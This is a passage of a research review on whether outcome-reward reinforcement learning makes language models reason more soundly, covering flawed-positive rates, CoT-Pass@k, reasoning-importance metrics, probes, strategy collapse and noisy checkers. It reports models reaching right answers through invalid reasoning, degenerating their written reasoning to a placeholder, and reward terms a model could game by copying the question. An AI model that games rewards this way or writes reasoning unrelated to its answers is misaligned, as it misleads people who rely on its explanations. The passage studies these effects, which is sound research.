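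ProcessBench, on which Zhang and colleagues tested step scorers, avoids this problem because its F1 score also counts accuracy on sound solutions, so a judge that rejects everything scores zero. FlawedPositiveBench, which Ding and colleagues built for *FAPO*, focuses on flawed solutions with correct answers. On such a test, an overly strict detector can have high recall but low precision.

A formal proof language removes the need for a judge, because a program can check every step. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in simple logical languages. Their checker tolerates small deviations in notation and reports the first substantive error. Models often made inferences in their proofs that they rejected when asked about them in isolation, so a model that writes an invalid step may still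 be able to recognize it as invalid. The method covers only problems stated in formal logic, and translating ordinary mathematical solutions into a formal language can introduce errors.

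## Whether training makes the reasoning sounder

To tell whether training made a model's reasoning sounder, researchers have to compare the model with its earlier versions, because flaws found after training may have been just as common before. The few studies that do this reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different properties of the reasoning.

### Counting only sound solutions

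Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning when it succeeds more often, tested the prediction with a stricter version of pass@k. In CoT-Pass@k, an attempt succeeds only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before it, are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions to a problem meet both conditions, the estimate for that problem is

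$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{k}}{\binom{G}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions drawn from the $G$ samples include none of the $D$ sound ones. Suppose four of eight solutions have the right answer but only one of those four is sound. Pass@2 is then 79 percent, while CoT-Pass@2 is 25 percent.

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with DAPO. By pass@k, the base model caught up as $k$ grew and in some cases overtook the trained one. By CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorized the answers.

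On one problem from the 2024 exam, the base model got the right answer by luck. The corners of a rhombus ABCD lie on a hyperbola, its diagonals cross at the origin, and the task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. But it also put a corner in the wrong place, which halved its result to 480, the correct answer to the problem.

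The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets of competition problems, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model was no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because DAPO's training data contained only mathematics problems with integer answers.

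The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each solution three times. Repeated checks make it less likely that a problem counts as solved because of one wrong verdict. Suppose a problem has 100 flawed solutions with the right answer and no sound ones, and each check accepts 10 percent of flawed solutions. With one check per solution, the problem almost certainly counts as solved. If a solution must pass three independent checks, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Three checks by the same model are probably not independent, so the actual reduction is smaller. The judge also treated missing steps as errors. The base model's solutions in the paper's examples are short, so part of the gap between the models may reflect how much each one writes down.

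### The share of flawed solutions during training

CoT-Pass@k measures whether a model can find a sound solution, but not how many of its correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. To track that share, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with the public DAPO recipe. Their run reached about 44 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50 percent for the original DAPO run. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, both on easy training questions and on hard ones, which the base model had failed in all 64 attempts.

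The reasoning improved slowly, however. Even after 180 training steps, when the model nearly always answered most of the easy questions correctly, a substantial fraction of the solutions were still flawed. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of solutions with sound reasoning.

Ding and colleagues found no improvement in a similar experiment. They first measured the share of flawed positives in three models, using Qwen3-32B as the judge, and found it to be 20 to 40 percent. They then trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on problems from the DAPO dataset with an outcome reward. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed at around 30 percent.

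Ding and colleagues also sorted problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much rarer on those it usually solved. They treat these groups as stages of learning and describe flawed positives as stepping stones toward sound solutions. But the comparison covers different problems at one point in time, and the problems a model usually solves may offer fewer opportunities for flawed solutions.

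A constant share overall is compatible with progress on each kind of problem, because training also brings harder problems within reach. For example, suppose a model writes 100 solutions to easy problems and 100 to hard ones, before and after training:

| Problems | Correct before | Of these, flawed | Correct after | Of these, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 18 (30%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
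| Hard | 0 | 0 | 30 | 13 (43%) |
| All | 60 | 18 (30%) | 110 | 33 (30%) |

The share of solutions with flawed reasoning decreases on the easy problems but is higher on the newly solved hard problems, so the overall share stays at 30 percent. Wen and colleagues' separate results for easy and hard questions fit this pattern, but it is unknown whether the pattern explains Ding and colleagues' run.

The table also shows that the number of flawed solutions can rise while their share of correct answers stays the same. Sound solutions increase from 42 to 77, so the model has become better at reasoning. Flawed positives increase from 18 to 33, so training also rewards more of them. Someone who relies on the argument behind a correct answer still faces a 30 percent risk that it is flawed.

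### Proofs that a program can check

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ScaleLogic, a set of computer-generated logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", but with made-up words for the properties. It then gives four candidate statements, exactly one of which follows from the list. The reward depended only on choosing that statement in the required format.

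The team designed the problems to prevent shortcuts. The made-up words change from problem to problem, so the model can't use what it knows about real things such as cats. The facts and candidates appear in random order. Each wrong candidate starts with a complete proof, which the generator breaks by removing or reversing one fact or rule chosen at random. The model therefore has to try to prove every candidate.

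For the audit, the team used problems with proofs eight levels deep and sampled four rollouts on each of 500 new problems. A program extracted the plain assertions from every rollout with a correct answer, leaving out suppositions, and a theorem prover checked whether each one followed from the given facts. As a reference, the team audited a second model, which had learned by imitating correct proofs:

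| | Trained on outcomes | Trained on correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with correct answers | 1,768 of 2,000 | 1,941 of 2,000 |
| Assertions per correct rollout | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that follow from the facts | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Correct rollouts that explicitly derive the chosen answer | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Correct rollouts whose earlier assertions support the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

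The audit is the strictest test of whether the argument supports its conclusion, and 89.4 percent of answers passed it. The 10.6 percent that failed is an upper limit on unsupported answers, because valid arguments that skip steps or work by elimination also fail.

Rollouts averaged 50.5 assertions, of which 94.6 percent followed from the facts, leaving an average of 2.7 per rollout that did not. If a single invalid step makes a solution flawed, many of these rollouts may be flawed positives, even though their other assertions support the answer.

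Wang and colleagues did not audit the model before training, so their results don't directly show that its reasoning improved, but a rough calculation suggests that it did. Before training, the model chose the right statement 34 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. If the model always either found a proof or guessed at random, 64 percent of its correct answers were guesses. After training, its accuracy was 88 percent, and under the same assumption 4 percent of its correct answers were guesses.

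Training the model to imitate correct proofs made its arguments cleaner but weakened its other abilities. Its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4 to 24.1 percent, whereas outcome training raised it to 55.7 percent.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Even a valid argument may have no influence on the answer, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore measured how much models use what they write. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and made the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability with the full reasoning. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

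$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model's answer is already settled at the first token, CIR is close to zero.

The second metric, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether the reasoning determines an answer on its own. The team deleted the answer from the reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from the remaining text twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they differ. A high score doesn't require every step, but a low average means the reasoning is too vague to follow.

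Neither metric measures whether the reasoning is valid. In the pencil problem, someone who follows the flawed solution's steps would probably reach the same number with or without seeing the question, so the reasoning would count as sufficient despite its errors. And a flawless proof has a CIR of zero if the model would have given the same answer without it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles such as small sudokus, matrix rotations and geometry problems. Each run used GRPO with an outcome reward, 20,000 examples and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer.

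To test whether these models needed to reason at all, the team trained other models to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average than reasoning first. On the other tasks, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate. The low scores thus mostly came from puzzles that the model could learn to solve without writing out any reasoning.

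Under outcome rewards, if the written steps don't change the chance of a right answer, their true advantage is zero. Training on average then neither reinforces nor discourages them, so nothing keeps the text informative. By the end of its training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

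Both metrics reliably increased only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63 percent of the tasks with smaller gains. The team also trained on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Both metrics rose there with an accuracy gain of 45 points, so 50 points is not a fixed boundary. The result probably depends on whether the model can improve much without using its written steps.

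### Teaching models to use their reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both metrics had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, and then continued with ordinary outcome rewards:

| Example solutions | CIR after training | SR after training |
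|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at around 30 percent without any examples and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of examples. Both metrics kept improving during the reinforcement learning that followed. Outcome rewards can evidently strengthen useful reasoning once the model produces it often enough.

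The second remedy adds each rollout's CIR or SR to its outcome reward and needs no example solutions. Training on either metric generally improved the other as well, while accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. The extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks that the model could hardly solve to begin with, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

The SR reward has two weaknesses. At the weight the team recommends, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with vague reasoning. A model could also raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning. To check for this, the team removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and SR still improved. Neither metric tests whether the steps are valid, so the experiments show that the reasoning became clearer and more influential, but not that it contained fewer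 errors.

### Looking for changes inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a model's internal activations instead of its text. They used GSM8K to test 13 published checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, a difference of three problems out of 128.

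The researchers planted an arithmetic error in an early step of a correct solution, for example by adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to distinguish corrupted solutions from clean ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a corrupted solution above a clean one, where guessing would score 0.5. Across the checkpoints, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Scores for two other kinds of error varied just as little.

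Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes scored 0.93 at the final answer, which shows they could detect changes there, but close to chance at the reasoning steps. The researchers conclude that training changed which answers the model gives rather than how it reasons.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model can make fewer errors of its own without any change in how its activations represent planted errors, and the study did not measure how often the model's own reasoning steps were valid. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the comparison misses any earlier change. In Wen and colleagues' run, CoT-Pass@k had already improved noticeably within 20 training steps, though they used a much larger model and harder problems. The high pass@256 also doesn't prove that the model could already solve the problems with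 sound reasoning, since pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning is flawed.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Starting model | Training problems | Judge or test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Sound share of correct answers rises slowly |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO mathematics | Qwen3-32B | Flawed share stays near 30% |
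| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Generated logic problems | Theorem prover | 89.4% of correct rollouts support their answer; no earlier figure |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 40 kinds of puzzle | Shortened reasoning; GPT-4o-mini | CIR falls on 19 tasks, SR on 17 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Hardest level of MATH | Shortened reasoning; GPT-4o-mini | CIR and SR rise |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B | Published training run, tested on GSM8K | Probes of activations | No change in how planted errors appear |

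Even for a single model, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning varies by task. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on outcomes and had Qwen3-32B judge its correct answers on three benchmarks. The judge found flawed reasoning in 15.5 percent of them on the 2024 AIME and 10.9 percent on the 2025 AIME, but 45.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. People who checked 20 correct answers from each benchmark found 4, 1 and 10 flawed ones, respectively. Guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions. ScaleLogic is also multiple-choice, but there the model had learned to find the proof nearly every time, so few of its correct answers came from guessing.

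The starting model also matters. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks that began with higher CIR or SR tended to end with higher values of the same measure, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This agrees with Barzilai and colleagues' proof that outcome rewards can fail to teach a weak model the correct steps. Results also varied with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. SR generally improved for the 7-billion-parameter version, though CIR stayed near zero on some tasks.

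Different starting models could also explain why Wen and colleagues saw the share of sound solutions rise while Ding and colleagues saw no change, even though both teams trained on DAPO problems with similar methods. Wen and colleagues started from a general model more than four times as large as Ding and colleagues' specialized mathematics model. But the teams also used different judges with different instructions. Wen and colleagues' judge looked for missing steps as well as errors, while Ding and colleagues' judge had the reference answer and looked for the first paragraph with an error. If training made solutions more complete without reducing the number of false statements, the first judge could record an improvement that the second would miss.

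## How training settles on the solution strategies that succeed early

An outcome reward is the same for every strategy that reaches the right answer, but the training update strengthens a successful strategy more if the model already uses it often. A strategy that is slightly more common early in training can therefore become the only one the model uses to solve a problem, whether or not it is sound.

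### Two strategies with equal success

Suppose that on some prompt a model uses strategy A 30 percent of the time and strategy B 20 percent of the time. Both always lead to the right answer, and the other 50 percent of its attempts are wrong. Each of the three options has a logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the expected change in each logit after one policy gradient step:

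$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,A_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_i$ is the advantage. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the model trains on its own samples, and it samples A more often than B.

The mean reward is 0.5. Without division by the standard deviation, A and B both have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong answers have −0.5. At a learning rate of 1, the logits change by +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\Delta z_i}$ gives 0.349, 0.221 and 0.389, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 36 percent for A, 23 percent for B and 41 percent for wrong answers. A has gained about twice as much probability as B, and the ratio of A to B has risen from 1.50 to 1.58.

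Under a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than the logits, the factor $\pi_i$ disappears. Both logits then rise by the same amount, so the ratio stays at 1.50. The table follows both kinds of update in small steps until wrong answers are rare:

| Wrong answers | A, ordinary gradient | B, ordinary gradient | A, natural gradient | B, natural gradient |
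|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 62% | 28% | 54% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 59% | 40% |

Both columns use the same reward, so the reward doesn't cause the loss of B. But Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use natural gradients for language models, because they take too much computation. The calculation also simplifies by treating a whole solution as a single choice.

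### The most common correct strategy takes over

Rad and colleagues prove the general version in the model they use to study checker errors. Let $y_i$ be the share of correct answers that use strategy $i$. In a large group, this share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \kappa\, y_i \Big( y_i - \sum_j y_j^2 \Big)$$

where $\kappa$ is positive as long as the model still makes some errors and the checker is better than chance. A strategy grows only if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares. In the example, A has 60 percent of the correct answers and B has 40, so the sum is 0.52 and only A grows. In the long run, the strategy with the highest initial share takes everything, unless two are exactly tied. Wrong strategies develop the other way and spread out evenly as they disappear.

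With real group sizes, a few lucky rollouts can also decide which of two strategies gets ahead if they start out almost equally common. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) describes the resulting feedback loop and explains why it is hard to reverse. A strategy that has become rare seldom appears in the rollouts, so training seldom reinforces it. At a probability of 1 percent, it appears in only 15 percent of groups of 16 rollouts.

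Training can even reinforce a common strategy more than a better but rarer one. Suppose a shortcut makes up 60 percent of attempts and works 80 percent of the time, sound reasoning makes up 10 percent and always works, and the other 30 percent of attempts fail. The mean reward is 0.58, so the shortcut's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13 and that of sound reasoning by only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.04. Once the strategies that always fail have nearly disappeared, the mean reward exceeds 0.8 and the shortcut's advantage turns negative. Sound reasoning then recovers, unless it has become too rare to be sampled.

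### When the common strategy is unsound

If strategy A in the first example is unsound and B is sound, accuracy rises from 50 to 99 percent, while the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning rises from 60 to more than 80 percent. Sound solutions grow from 20 to 28 percent of all attempts, then fall to 17 percent.

The condition in Wen and colleagues' theorem holds throughout, because sound attempts always succeed, while unsound ones, which include the wrong answers, sometimes fail. The expected advantage of sound reasoning is therefore positive at every step, but its probability eventually falls because A's logit rises faster. A positive expected advantage guarantees that a response becomes more common when only two responses are possible, but not when there are three and training follows the ordinary gradient.

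This is a calculation, and no experiment described here has tracked an unsound strategy displacing a sound one. Studies of diversity count how many correct solutions survive training but don't check the reasoning behind them. The studies that did check the reasoning didn't sort solutions by strategy. They found that the share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning rose slowly (Wen and colleagues) or stayed level (Ding and colleagues). The mechanism depends only on reward and frequency, so it should apply to unsound strategies, but how often it makes reasoning worse is unknown.

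### Entropy falls as scores rise

Researchers usually track the narrowing through policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. For a single choice it is

$$H = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

and for a language model it is averaged over all tokens. It is zero when the model always makes the same choice. In the first example, entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.07 in the first step, because the model moves away from its most common option, the wrong answers. It then falls to 0.51 by the time only 1 percent of answers are wrong. With a natural gradient it would still fall to 0.72, so part of the decline only reflects the disappearance of errors.

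Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. A simple formula fits the relation between validation score $R$ and entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data, but hardly on the algorithm. When entropy reaches zero, the score can't exceed $b - a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted the final score 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

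The formula describes runs without entropy control, and Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal. In their experiments, a method that kept entropy more than ten times higher also scored better, so a model doesn't have to lose entropy to improve. But standard ways of keeping entropy up did not help. An entropy bonus had little effect when small and made entropy explode when large. An intermediate bonus stabilized entropy without raising scores, and a KL penalty stabilized it but lowered performance.

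A model can also lose entropy before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to imitate example solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes through the data, then applied GRPO to each version. More imitation training raised accuracy before reinforcement learning from 15.1 to 18.7 percent, but lowered the best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning from 80.6 to 48.1 percent. The low-entropy versions produced nearly identical rollouts, and once accuracy fell below 8.3 percent, most groups of eight contained no correct answer and so provided no training signal. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which started with an accuracy of at least 35 percent, did not show this reversal.

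### Many wordings of one strategy

Token entropy is a poor measure of how many strategies a model uses. The total entropy of its solutions is the entropy of its choice of strategy plus the average entropy within each strategy. If training favors a strategy that the model can write in many ways, the entropy over strategies can fall while the total rises. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, constructs a case in which the entropy over strategies drops from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy over tokens grows from 6.85 to 7.27. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) adds that average token entropy mixes successful with failed solutions and reasoning with formatting, and concludes that higher overall entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better training.

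In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) define strategies by how training affects them. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one also makes the other more likely and they respond similarly to updates on other solutions. On 500 MATH problems, these groups largely matched the methods a language model identified in the solutions. Huang and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates and long solutions, GRPO and two related training methods tend to concentrate on a single strategy per prompt. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy first improved and later dropped abruptly, even with a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

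They also prove that a fixed penalty can't always prevent concentration. For a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives strategy $i$ a share proportional to

$$\nu_i^{\text{ref}}\, e^{R_i/\beta}$$

where $\nu_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its share in the reference model and $R_i$ its average reward. Suppose two strategies start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.04$, the better one ends up with 92 percent, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it gets more than 99.9 percent. If the rewards are equal, however, the best policy keeps the reference ratio. The proof therefore covers strategies with different success rates, where some concentration may be desirable, and doesn't rule out that a penalty protects a less common strategy that works equally well.

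Huang and colleagues explain the drop in accuracy with a second theorem, that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. This minimum applies across a whole test set, but a model can be highly accurate on a single problem with hardly any variety in its strategies.

### Counting different correct solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to measure this variety without a model as judge. Its problems have many correct solutions, and a program determines both whether a solution is right and which one it is. In graph coloring, for example, each valid coloring counts as a separate solution. The measure of diversity is the chance that two correct responses differ, or $1 - \sum_i y_i^2$. For strategies A and B, it starts at 0.48 and falls to 0.29 by the time 1 percent of answers are wrong.

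The diversity of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of problem and three training methods. The decline was sharpest in Python programming, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

Leading models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol colored all 128 graphs at the third difficulty level correctly in each of eight attempts, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colorings per graph. These models have gone through many kinds of training, so the result can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone. ModeBench counts only valid solutions, so its results concern the loss of good alternatives rather than the spread of flawed ones.

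### The debate over pass@k

Losing a strategy matters most when a model gets many attempts at each problem. Suppose one strategy solves 80 percent of problems, another solves only the other 20 percent, and the model can't tell which kind of problem it has. If it uses the first strategy 60 percent of the time, it solves 56 percent of problems on the first attempt and practically all of them within 64 attempts. If training raises the use of the first strategy to 99 percent, first-attempt accuracy rises to 79 percent, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) falls to 89 percent.

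In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models in several model families did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new reasoning.

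To check whether base models' rare correct answers were just lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base model's rare successes can therefore come from sound reasoning, but the checks cover few competition problems. When Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@k, which counts only sound solutions, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME.

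Liu proves that, given enough attempts per problem, the base model can overtake the trained one but doesn't always. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any gain in first-attempt accuracy lowers the success rate on some problem. The base model must overtake the trained one if the hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success, but it need not if a strategy that training favors can also solve those problems. The published results that Liu examined include both outcomes. On Omni-MATH, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO led its base model by 14.9 points at one attempt and 3.0 at 64, but trailed by 0.8 at 256. On 500 MATH problems, the trained model stayed ahead up to 256 attempts.

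Liu's paper also claims that reinforcement can't extend what a model can solve. This conclusion depends on the proof's assumption that each strategy's success rate stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that gets better at carrying out a strategy or learns a new one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models by adding guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the base model's limit. The new reasoning came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can extend what a model can solve.

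### Changing which tokens training can move

GRPO's clipping restricts increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. With the usual limit of 0.2, training has no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO therefore raised the upper limit to 0.28. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the direction of the effect: entropy rose when the upper limit was removed and fell when the lower one was removed. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that raising the limit for all tokens also lets the probabilities of dominant ones keep growing, so they raise it for rare tokens and lower it for common ones.

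Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that reduce entropy most. For each token, they multiply two deviations from the batch average, that of its log probability and that of its advantage. The product is high for common tokens in correct solutions and for rare tokens in wrong ones. Clip-Cov leaves a random 0.02 percent of all tokens, drawn from those with high products, out of the update. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest products. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

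| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The higher limit helped early in training, but performance later became unstable and declined. All these scores measure only final answers. Higher entropy keeps alternative strategies available but doesn't make the model prefer those with sound reasoning.

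### Learning mainly from wrong answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained only on its correct solutions, with a reward of +1, and the other only on its wrong solutions, with a reward of −1. The version trained on correct solutions became more accurate on the first attempt, but its entropy fell quickly, and it did worse than the base model when given more than eight attempts per problem. The version trained on wrong solutions kept its entropy close to the original level and did as well as or better than the base model at every number of attempts up to 256.

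Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training shifts probability between tokens. Reinforcing a sampled correct token takes probability from every alternative, including other correct ones. Penalizing a wrong token moves some of its probability to the alternatives, in proportion to how likely they already are.

In the two-strategy example, however, training on correct solutions and training on wrong ones give the same average update. Both change the logits by +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25, because raising the total probability of right answers is the same as lowering that of wrong ones. The difference must come from sampling noise and from details such as clipping and length normalization. When all eight rollouts are correct, training on correct solutions still pushes the model toward the ones it happened to sample, while training on wrong solutions stops because there are none.

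This approach never reinforces a flawed positive directly, but an unsound strategy that reaches the right answer still avoids the penalty and gains some of the probability taken from penalized responses. Zhu and colleagues also tested a compromise that rewards correct answers but gives more weight to penalizing wrong ones, and it improved pass@k on three mathematics benchmarks. They didn't check whether the reasoning behind correct answers became sounder.

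### Keeping several strategies in use

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model different strategies to try. Before training, another language model writes several short suggestions for each problem, without calculations or answers. Each suggestion gets its own group of rollouts, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one strategy from improving much faster than the others. On mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, Mesh Learning beat the other methods by up to 13.4 points with Qwen models and 11.5 with Phi models. Some of the gain may come from the knowledge in the suggestions rather than from balancing the strategies.

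d'Aliberti and colleagues' method, Re:Max, needs no outside suggestions. The first time the model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, the software stores it. Training then returns to all stored solutions equally often, however rarely the model now produces them. This raised both accuracy and diversity for three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

Both methods preserve strategies based on whether they lead to correct final answers. They can save a sound strategy that would otherwise disappear, but in a problem like the 64-liter tank, they would preserve the strategy of crossing out digits just as well.

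## Training on deliberately corrupted rewards

Mistakes by the answer checker are easier to study than flawed positives, which someone has to find by reading the reasoning. Researchers can take an accurate checker, corrupt its verdicts at a rate they choose, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the accurate verdicts. In some of these experiments, models learned almost as well with 40 percent of the rewards reversed. In others, training with a checker that responded to a single word destroyed a model's ability to add numbers.

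### Why random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $e_+$ and rejects right ones with probability $e_-$, whatever else the response contains. If $r$ is the reward that an error-free checker would give, the observed reward is on average

$$e_+ + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - e_+ - e_-$$

where $J$ is Youden's index. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$, the mean observed reward is $e_+ + Jp$. Subtracting this mean removes $e_+$ and leaves an average advantage of $J(r-p)$. An error-free checker would give $r-p$, so random errors multiply the average signal by $J$.

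If a checker accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of correct ones, $J = 1 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.5$. When the model is right half of the time, correct answers get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the mean reward is 0.45. The average advantages are then +0.25 for correct answers and −0.25 for wrong ones, half of what they would be with an error-free checker.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which random errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors then multiply the signal by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the noisy ones. In the example, this factor is 0.50 for a problem the model solves half of the time and 0.26 for one it solves 5 percent of the time. The factor is smaller for the harder problem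 because the checker's errors cause most of the variation in its rewards.

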